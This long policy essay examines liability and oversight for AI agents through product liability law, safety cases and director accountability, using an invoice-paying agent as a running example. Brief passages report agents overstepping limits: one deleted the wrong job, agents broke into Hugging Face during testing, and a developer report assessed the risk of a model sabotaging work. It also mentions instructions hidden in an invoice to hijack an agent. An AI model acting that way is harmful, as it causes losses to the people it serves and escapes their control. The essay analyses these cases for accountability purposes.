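American product liability law is mostly state law and varies by state. Someone who sues over an agent will often allege a design defect, which is a flaw in the design that every copy shares. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

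This test is much easier to meet for the software around an agent's model than for the model itself, since few plaintiffs could say how to build a better neural network. In the timber case, the risk was foreseeable because fraudsters often send invoices with changed bank details. The provider could have stored each supplier's account number and displayed a warning when it changed. The provider might answer that suppliers change banks for good reasons and that more warnings would tire the clerks. A court would then weigh the burden of the warning, including the extra fatigue, against the fraud it would prevent.

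Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets plaintiffs use either approach. If they show that the design caused the injury, the court can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

An American furniture maker would probably still lose, because US courts generally do not award product liability damages for purely financial losses. It would have to sue under its contract with the provider, which may well limit what the provider owes. American courts also have not settled whether software is a product. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI could proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

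California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the law creates no new liability, and defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault, such as the person who approved the agent's action.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones under federal law. Neither that bill nor the AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, gives an injured person a claim unless it becomes law.

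### Does a human in the loop protect the manufacturer?

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that American law lets AI companies use people as liability shields. A "human in the loop" takes part in a particular decision together with an algorithm, as an approver does. Tschider accepts that some products need such a person to work and that others use one to catch malfunctions. But a company can also include one to absorb liability or reduce its regulatory duties.

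Manufacturers have long defended themselves by arguing that the injured user made a mistake, and a company that makes its users supervise the product can argue this more often. In most states, the user's share of the fault reduces the compensation, and in a minority a negligence claim can fail completely if the user was even partly at fault. Companies also use contracts to limit what they owe and to require consumers to supervise systems that consumers cannot understand. Elish's moral crumple zone concerned who gets the blame, and Tschider adds that when a case is decided on the user's mistake, nobody properly examines whether the technology was safe. She proposes a statute that would move liability to the "humans outside the loop" who design, test and govern the system.

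Tschider's argument is most persuasive when the approver is also the victim. If the approver is instead a repair shop technician who wipes a customer's phone, his fault does not count against the customer. In some states, though, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, so a careless repair shop could still reduce what the provider owes.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, can handle agents if legislators and courts make some targeted changes. In his view, AI largely resembles traditional products, and many scholars exaggerate the differences. He attributes the new difficulties mainly to very complex systems and to systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who bear their costs.

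He compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where courts have found ways to decide cases even though it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. He would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help American plaintiffs considerably, because proving a manufacturing defect does not require them to propose an alternative design.

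Herbosch also distinguishes a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car from a patient who doesn't know the hospital is using AI. The two have very different amounts of control, as do the customer who runs the file-copying agent at home and the one who hands her phone to a repair shop.

Herbosch seems right that courts need no new theory to examine a permission prompt, a fairly ordinary piece of software design. But this does not answer Tschider, because contract terms and the user's own fault are also part of ordinary law. Legislators could deal with both without rebuilding tort law. The EU has largely done so for the harms its Directive covers, though a provider can still point to a careless approval by the victim.

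### Unpredictable agents, innovation and open models

Providers can object that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do, and the Directive contains a defence that seems to help them. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. States may depart from this defence. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that nine states, including Germany, have chosen to keep it, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

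The defence for undiscoverable defects in the EU's new Product Liability Directive may not help providers of agents much. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A defect is also different from the particular mistake it leads to. Nobody could have predicted which job Anthropic's agent would try to delete when a user wrote "cancel my job", but people who build agents know that they sometimes overreach. If the defect is that nothing limits what an agent can destroy, a provider can discover it without predicting the mistake. No court has yet had to decide this under the directive.

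Critics also fear that liability will discourage innovation. When the European Parliament debated AI in October 2026, Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act is a poor substitute for liability because it regulates how companies build and use AI and does not compensate people for their losses.

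The lawmakers behind the Directive expected it to encourage the use of AI, because customers would have the same protection whatever the technology and companies would know their legal position. Evidence from other industries is mixed. The burden on small companies may be the more serious problem. Januschewsky, who was about to let outsiders test a self-built email app, thinks the new liability matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that write software. A one-person company faces the same strict liability as Microsoft but doesn't have Microsoft's lawyers. If it supplies a component to a larger manufacturer, the manufacturer can agree not to pass the cost of a claim back to it, but this doesn't help a small company that sells its own agent.

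Some supporters of liability think the Directive covers too little. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm during testing, before a company sells anything. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the Directive by proving that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the Directive may not cover an agent still in testing. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

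Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to fit into product liability because their developers lose control of them on release. A developer cannot recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards, and it might stop publishing models if it had to pay for harm caused by what others built with them. The Directive partly meets this concern by excluding free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into an agent and sells it, the company is liable for the model's defects instead of the model's developers. This seems fair, since the company chose the model and could have tested it.

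It is not always clear what the exemption covers. Supplying software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software, counts as commercial. Januschewsky suspects that even a free tool on a company's website would fall under the new rules, but is not sure. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not count as open-source. If a hobbyist builds an agent at home from a free model and it wipes a neighbour's computer, there may be no manufacturer to claim against, and the neighbour would then have to show that the hobbyist was negligent.

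## The case for requiring a safety case before deployment

Product liability can compensate a customer only after an agent has caused harm, such as deleting their photographs. Britain is stricter with oil platforms, which a company may not run until a regulator has accepted its safety case, a written explanation of why the platform is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power also rely on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

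Supporters would extend the duty to companies that run AI agents. Such a company chose the agent, connected it to a bank account and benefits from its work, so it is well placed to find out what could go wrong. A safety case regime requires the company to show that the agent is safe enough before deploying it, instead of leaving the victim to prove a defect afterwards. The duty can also cover losses that the EU's product liability rules leave out, such as the furniture maker's €38,000.

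### Piper Alpha and the offshore regulations

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump during maintenance. The platform tracked such work with written permits, but the night shift started the pump without knowing that the valve was missing, and the escaping gas ignited. According to *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the disaster would not have occurred if workers had sealed off the pump, for example by inserting a metal plate. A plate would have held back the gas whether or not the night shift had read the permits.

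Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. When the government presented his report to Parliament in November 1990, the minister called the disaster Britain's most serious industrial accident in over 50 years (Hansard, 1990). Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted them all, according to Energy Voice. One moved responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which also oversaw oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

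Another led to the safety case regulations of 1992. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains that each company had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 1995, nobody could legally run an installation without an accepted safety case.

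The regulations have since changed, but the main duties remain. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the "duty holder" is the operator of a production platform or the owner of another installation, such as a drilling rig. The duty holder, rather than the company that made the pump or the worker who signed the permit, must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess the risks and show how it will control them. For a new production platform, the duty holder normally sends the safety case to the regulator at least six months before operations begin.

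After the regulator accepts a case, the duty holder must review it thoroughly at least every five years. If the duty holder wants to make a material change, it normally submits a revised case three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also order revisions. If it rejects the duty holder's response, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

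### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence is something an outsider can inspect, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports a claim and how several smaller claims together support the main one.

For the invoice agent, the duty holder would most naturally be the furniture maker, which decides what the agent can reach, although the provider would have to supply some of the evidence. Its main claim might be that no single error or fraud will cost it more than €20,000 in wrong payments made by the agent. The claim applies only to the current settings and tools, and it does not cover other harms, such as leaked data. Four smaller claims support it:

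| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| **Permission scope:** The agent can pay only accounts on a verified list, and it cannot change the list. | The bank's settings, notes of the phone call that verified each account, and 200 failed attempts to make the agent pay an unlisted account |
| **Payment limits:** The bank blocks the agent's payments once they reach €10,000 in a day. | The bank's settings, and a test that splits €12,000 across seven invoices |
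| **Detection:** Staff notice a wrong payment before the agent can pay anyone on a third day. | A bookkeeper's daily calls to suppliers about payments over €500, and the results of monthly drills |
| **Reversal:** Staff can cut off the agent's bank access within ten minutes and ask the bank to recall the money. | A timed drill, and the bank's written recall procedure |

If a fraudster gets onto the verified list, the agent can send at most €10,000 a day for the two days it takes to detect the fraud, for a total of €20,000. The furniture maker should not subtract any money it hopes to recover from this figure, because the fraudster may already have emptied the account. If detection took five days, the possible loss would rise to €50,000.

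The furniture maker's old settings could not have supported any such claim. The €50,000 ceiling applied to each payment, so ten payments could have totalled €500,000. Anyone who tried to write a safety case would have discovered this before the agent paid its first invoice. The new daily limit would have blocked the fraudulent timber payment even without the verified list. But it would also block a genuine €38,000 timber invoice, which someone would then have to pay without the agent.

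Suppose the furniture maker wants to raise the daily limit to €50,000, arguing that a person approves every payment over €2,000. The audit log can prove that someone clicked "approve" each time, but the safety case needs separate evidence that the clerk will refuse the wrong payments.

The monthly fake invoices suggested earlier could supply some. It would be encouraging if the clerk caught twenty fakes out of twenty, but a clerk who misses one in seven would still do that about 5% of the time. At one fake a month, the test would take 20 months. The fakes would have to arrive on busy afternoons as well as quiet ones, and the clerk would have to see the same screen as usual.

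Even excellent results would not support a claim about the maximum loss. A clerk who catches 95% of fraudulent invoices makes large losses rarer, but an invoice that gets through can still cost €50,000. The furniture maker could make a weaker claim about how often it expects a large loss, or it could keep the lower limit. If the clerk is too busy to check invoices properly, that now weakens the company's case before deployment, instead of being held against the clerk after a loss.

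### The person in the driving seat

Britain has also decided in law when a person should stop being accountable for a machine. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without needing someone to watch the road and step in.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to pass the test for authorisation. This will typically be the manufacturer or the software developer, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound. The government can fine it, and can suspend the authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence.

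The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the authorised feature is driving, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. They still have a driver's other duties, and the immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls. They lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the equipment to use the feature where it isn't authorised.

The car may prompt the user-in-charge to take over, much as an AI agent prompts a person for permission. The Act requires the government to make rules ensuring, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the person can notice the request and has enough time to prepare, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. If the time runs out, the person generally becomes responsible for the driving, but the car must still deal safely with their failure to respond. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape responsibility by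 issuing the request half a second before a crash. There are no comparable rules for how long an accounts clerk must be given to examine an invoice before approving it.

The Act does not require a safety case, but a related draft United Nations regulation would. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government public consultation, manufacturers would have to provide a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. In June 2026 the government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

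Most of the British scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government closed its consultation on a draft on 9 September 2026 but still had to consult on the details of authorisation. According to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS, full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

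A separate permit scheme for trials of driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but when Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, they used ordinary private hire licences. Each car therefore has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible while the software drives. For now, these drivers are in much the same position as the clerk. Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The cars still carried drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

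The debate in London also shows why a safety case has to specify where and how people will use the system. The government's consultation cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) replies that results from American cities may not apply to London's complex roads. Similarly, an agent provider's tests on other customers' invoices may not apply to a new customer, because the others may have tidier records or fewer suppliers.

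### What AI developers have to show

The developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write documents that resemble safety cases. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at first carried out safety case reviews before public releases when a model reached certain dangerous levels of capability. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

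In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the company's work or other people's. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with this conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published another such report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

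Some rules now call for similar arguments. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission a report on each of their most capable models. They must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that justification. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

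Neither the code nor SB 53 makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its argument, as an oil company must. Both also address extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, and an office agent that pays the wrong supplier is far below that threshold. No general rule in the EU or the United States requires the furniture maker to write the safety case shown in the table.

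### Safety on paper

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the aircraft's safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

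Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. A passage from the review in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* suggests that nobody looked harder because the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after 30 years of successful flying.

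A company could easily repeat this mistake with an agent. It might buy a safety case from a consultant, file it and never show it to the clerk. The clerk could have told the consultant that the approval screen leaves out the bank account. A year of correct payments would then make everyone more confident in the safety case, even if no one had yet attempted fraud.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", since their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, with front-line staff having a major role in writing them.

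Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A summary of her arguments in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion, adds that reviewers have the same bias and that regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every argument individually. The summary argues for specific rules based on past experience.

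In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson replies that a strong regulator's job is to challenge the company's argument. He adds that specific rules don't avoid the problem, because they rest on an unproven assumption that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime while working for HSE, so he is hardly neutral, but he agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, also accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. The later comparison with other industries covers what accident records can add.

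Wilkinson's reply is weaker for office agents, because no regulator challenges their safety cases. An insurer, a bank or an outside auditor might do it instead. The reviewer should try to prove the case wrong. In the table, for instance, the bookkeeper phones suppliers only about payments over €500. A fraudster on the verified list could send twenty €499 invoices a day, stay just under the €10,000 limit and avoid every call. The claims about two-day detection and maximum loss would then both be false. The furniture maker could fix this by adding up each day's payments to the same account before deciding whom to call.

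Leveson's preference for specific rules also makes sense for well-known dangers. Every company that lets an agent pay suppliers should verify changed bank details, and it would be wasteful to make each one work this out in its own safety case. According to Wilkinson, Cullen himself concluded that offshore safety needed both specific rules and general goals.

### Small companies and frequent updates

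Safety cases can be expensive. HSE's evaluation estimated that the offshore industry would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. Researchers who surveyed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation found wide support for the idea, but many managers thought the process too bureaucratic, which was a particular problem for smaller companies. One complained about having to write separate cases for installations of identical design.

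A ten-person company cannot employ a safety engineer for its invoice agent, but it doesn't need one to write a two-page case. Lawmakers could also exempt agents that can do little damage, such as one that drafts invoices but cannot send money. For other agents, the provider could write the parts that are the same for every customer. The 2015 offshore regulations already allow one case to cover several production platforms if the regulator agrees. Customers might sign the provider's template without reading it, which would repeat the Nimrod mistake. Customers would still have to fill in their own limits, name the person who checks the payments and run the drills themselves.

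Frequent updates are harder to deal with. An oil platform may stay much the same for years, whereas a provider can replace an agent's model several times a year. If the furniture maker had to wait three months for permission each time, it might spend much of the year running an outdated model, possibly one with known security flaws.

A well-designed safety case can reduce this problem by relying as little as possible on the model's behavior. In the invoice example, the bank enforces the daily limit and a bookkeeper looks for wrong payments, so neither claim depends on which model reads the invoices. If the furniture maker had instead claimed that the agent matches 99.5% of invoices correctly, it would need new evidence after every model update.

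The claim that the agent cannot change the verified list falls somewhere in between. A more capable model might find an untested way around the restriction, so the furniture maker should repeat its 200 attempts after each update, which software can do overnight. A new tool needs more attention than a new model. If the provider lets the agent edit supplier records, and the bank takes its verified list from those records, the agent could add an account and then pay it. The furniture maker would need to know about the new tool before the agent could use it.

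## The case for holding company officers accountable

The furniture maker's officers approve the budget and the risk policy, so they decide whether a bookkeeper gets time to phone suppliers every day and whether anybody repeats the tests when the provider changes the agent. The clerk cannot make these decisions, and often the configurer cannot either. On this view, the officers should answer personally for how their company sets up its agents.

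The officers may have had good reasons for letting one person approve payments of up to €50,000, since suppliers like prompt payment and a second signature takes time. But only they could have hired another reviewer, or told the purchasing department to stop complaining when the clerk held an invoice back.

Supporters add that a penalty on the company may never reach the people who made the decision, because the shareholders pay it, sometimes years later, when the officers have moved on. A director whose own money or job is at risk has more reason to ask about the agent before it makes its first payment. Directors would answer for whether the company decided, on adequate information, what the agent could access and who would monitor it, but they would not have to check invoices themselves.

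The EU already has rules of this kind for cybersecurity, in two laws that it adopted on the same day in December 2022.

### What NIS2 requires of management bodies

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), is the broader of the two. It covers sectors such as energy, transport, health care, food and some manufacturing. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million, and to some smaller ones that provide critical services.

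Article 20 requires the management body to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must ensure that the management body "can be held liable" if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. Members of the body must also take training so that they can recognise risks and judge how security practices affect the organisation's services.

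Article 21 sets out the measures, which must be proportionate to the risk and take account of the organisation's size and the cost. They include backups, access control, incident handling and supplier security. Organisations also need a procedure for assessing whether their measures work, so a board cannot approve a control and then assume it works.

Fines under NIS2 fall on the organisation. The directive distinguishes "essential" entities, mostly large organisations in the most critical sectors, from "important" ones. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for an essential entity, and at least €7 million or 1.4%, again whichever is higher, for an important one.

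The harshest measure against an individual is a temporary ban on working as chief executive or legal representative. Authorities can seek it only at essential entities outside the public sector, after other orders have failed and the company has then missed a final deadline. The ban ends once the company does what the authority required, so its purpose is more to make the company fix the problem than to punish past mistakes.

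A broader provision, which applies to both kinds of entity, requires that people who represent or control an organisation have the power to make it comply. Member states must make it possible to hold these people liable if they fail in their duty to do so.

### Stricter duties for financial firms

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. Under NIS2, sector-specific laws take precedence if their requirements are at least equivalent, and DORA counts as such a law. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law, whereas DORA is a regulation and has applied directly since January 2025.

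Article 5 of DORA gives the management body "the ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's technology risk. The management body must decide how much of this risk the firm will tolerate, set the budget for dealing with it, and approve the policy on outside technology suppliers. It must also set up reporting channels so that it hears about major incidents and important changes planned by suppliers. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* considers this a deep change, although boards already had some responsibility for this risk.

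Directors must also actively keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training that matches their firm's risks. A course taken before the firm used agents would hardly be enough.

Under DORA, when a firm breaks the rules, authorities must be able to penalise members of its management body and other individuals who are responsible under national law, subject to that law's conditions. DORA leaves the size of most fines to the member states, but authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how responsible the person was and how much the person can afford to pay. They must normally publish final penalties with the names of those responsible, but can withhold a name if publishing it would be disproportionate.

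### From the boardroom to the invoice agent

Neither law covers the furniture maker. NIS2 covers manufacturers of machinery, vehicles and electronics, among others, but not of furniture. A company with 120 staff that makes woodworking machines and buys the same invoice agent would be an important entity under NIS2. It would normally remain one however large it grew, because only organisations in certain sectors become essential through size. The temporary ban would therefore not apply to its chief executive. An insurer that used the agent to pay its bills would come under DORA instead.

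Neither law mentions AI agents in these duties, but the duties cover much of what a configurer decides:

| Part of the agent's set-up | NIS2 | DORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accounts and data it can reach** | The company needs policies on access control. | Policies must limit access to what legitimate and approved tasks require. |
| **The provider** | The company must consider each direct supplier's weaknesses and how securely it develops software. | The board approves the policy on suppliers and must hear about important planned changes. |
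| **A new tool or a higher payment limit** | The company must consider security when it buys, develops and maintains systems. | Staff must record, test, approve and verify changes to systems, and most firms must reassess the risk after a major change. |
| **A serious incident** | The company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. | The firm must review its whole framework for technology risk. |

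The machine maker's board might approve a policy that every agent has its own identity, can reach only the accounts it needs and cannot change its own permissions. The configurer would turn this policy into settings without the board approving each one, and an auditor would compare the settings with the policy.

Now suppose the configurer is in a hurry and breaks the policy by giving the agent the finance director's login, which can pay from every company account. The directors would have a good defence if they had paid for regular audits and acted on the results. Their position would be much weaker if the policy had never mentioned agents, or if they had not responded to two audit reports about shared logins.

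A limit of €50,000 with one approval is harder to judge, because neither law sets a figure. The directors would have to show that they had some basis for it, such as the size of the company's usual invoices and the results of tests of how well the clerk checks. A safety case would supply much of this evidence.

### A secure agent can still decide badly

Both laws are mainly about security. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice and they made the agent add a new account to the verified list, that would clearly be a security failure at the company paying the bill.

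The timber fraud is a less clear case, because the fraudster broke into the supplier's email and never entered the furniture maker's systems. A lawyer could argue that the false account number compromised the authenticity of the payment data, but the agent's login was safe and the software did what its designers intended.

These rules apply even less to the biased lending agent that Darapaneni and colleagues imagined. It could have narrow permissions and a complete audit log and still treat women worse than men. DORA's definition of technology risk is somewhat broader than the everyday meaning of security, since it includes threats to the security of a firm's operations and processes. It might cover an agent that paid every invoice twice, but probably not one that consistently chose slightly worse suppliers, though the loss could be larger.

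Many organisations are also outside the scope of both laws. A ten-person firm may be the least able to survive a €38,000 loss, but its directors usually have no duties under either law. They still have the general duties that company law places on every director.

### What "liable" means in Germany and the Netherlands

National law, not Article 20 of NIS2, determines whom a director must compensate and how careless the director must have been to be liable.

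Germany's law implementing the Directive came into force in December 2025. It requires managers to put the security measures into practice and oversee them, whereas the Directive requires managers to approve the measures rather than put them into practice. Managers who culpably breach this duty owe compensation to their own company, normally under the company law that already applied to them. The rule does not give a customer whose data was stolen a claim against the managing director.

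German company law was already strict before NIS2. The managing director of a GmbH, the usual legal form for smaller companies, is liable for ordinary negligence. If there is a dispute about whether managers took enough care, they largely have to prove that they did. They are protected when a reasonable, adequately informed business decision turns out badly, but generally not when they breach a statutory duty. A manager who skipped access controls to save money could once have defended that as a business decision. At a company that NIS2 covers, it may now be a breach of the law and so fall outside this protection.

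Book 2 of the Dutch Civil Code requires directors to perform their duties properly, but courts hold them liable to the company only if they deserve a "serious reproach", which requires more than an ordinary mistake. The board is responsible collectively, so each director can owe the full amount for improper management unless they were not seriously to blame and did what they could to limit the consequences. *NIS2 bestuurdersaansprakelijkheid*, a guide from the Dutch security firm Absolute Security, describes how a shareholder or liquidator could hold a director to account if the board neglected its duties under Article 20 of NIS2 and serious damage followed. The regulator would fine the company rather than the director.

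Suppose a thief uses the machine maker's shared login to steal €400,000. If the managing director had ignored two urgent written warnings about the login, the company would have a good claim against the director in both Germany and the Netherlands. If the only warning had been on page 70 of an audit report that the director had skimmed, the claim might succeed in Germany and fail in the Netherlands.

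Somebody also has to bring the claim. A managing director who owns all the shares will not sue himself, and a supervisory board may not want to argue publicly about a decision it knew of at the time. A claim becomes more likely when a new owner or an insolvency administrator takes over and has no reason to spare the old management.

### How supervisors apply the rules to AI

*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB), in its annual review, found deficiencies in cybersecurity and technology at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. These findings do not penalize any director, but they suggest that a bank's systems can stay weak for quite some time even when its board is formally responsible for technology risk.

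*Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), by Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, explains how it expects firms to apply DORA to AI. The guidance covers an AI system from development and testing to retirement. It is not binding, but Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) explains that firms should bring AI fully into their existing controls on technology and suppliers, and that the management body remains accountable for overseeing the risk. This includes AI that staff develop outside the IT department. An invoice agent that a finance employee built would therefore need the same controls as the firm's main software.

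According to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*, the guidance leaves out the model's logic and its autonomy. For an agent, these are a large part of the problem, so a firm could follow all of the guidance and still have little idea how its agent chooses between two plausible suppliers.

Supervisors spent much of 2026 on a different danger, attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in banks' software. In July, the ECB's *Letter on AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) required the large banks it supervises to submit action plans by the end of October. The letter made management bodies primarily responsible for the response and suggested they might have to reconsider their budgets and risk tolerance, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB calls significant institutions to draft an action plan* (2026). The *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), from the three European Supervisory Authorities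 for finance, addressed technology risks from the most capable models and set out steps firms could take against them. Good defenses against outside attackers do not show that a bank has its own agents under control.

Bank regulators in the US and Europe are also examining banks' own agents and the safeguards around them, according to Ofonagoro's *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026). More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools (ECB, *Written overview for the exchange of views*, 2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde said in autumn 2026 that most uses still involved limited autonomy but that agents were gaining discretion in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

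The rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that companies report incidents under NIS2, DORA and several other laws through a single entry point. In January 2026, it proposed amendments to NIS2 that would treat more mid-sized companies as important entities instead of essential ones, which would remove the threat of a temporary ban on their chief executives.

### Knight Capital and the annual certificate

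American stockbrokers have had a rule like this for automated trading since 2010. Under the market access rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, had such a certificate when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme but had missed one of eight servers, where the new orders set off an old, defective function. According to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the system could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It made millions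 of unintended trades within 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had a limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the orders when the trades exceeded it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the firm relied on people to monitor its exposure. A person can do little about a system that makes thousands of trades a second, and a spending limit that exists only in a policy document would do just as little to stop an agent.

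The SEC, the American securities regulator, also criticised how Knight had reviewed its controls. Knight's staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and had paid too little attention to how the trading system might malfunction. The certificate was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

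The chief executive's signature on the certificate did not prevent the loss, but an automatic block could have limited it within minutes, whoever had signed. This supports laws that specify which controls companies need, and suggests that a duty on officers adds little unless somebody tests those controls.

In a later case, the SEC charged a chief executive over the certificate for the first time. He had signed it without being familiar with the rule, knowing who at the firm was responsible for compliance, or asking properly about the annual review, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules*. In another case, the SEC found that a firm had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations*. The firm paid $12.5 million.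 A €50,000 ceiling at a company whose largest genuine invoice is €40,000 has much the same weakness.

### TSB and the letter from its supplier

British regulators have fined an individual officer over a technology failure. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform over a weekend. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not get into their accounts. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months.

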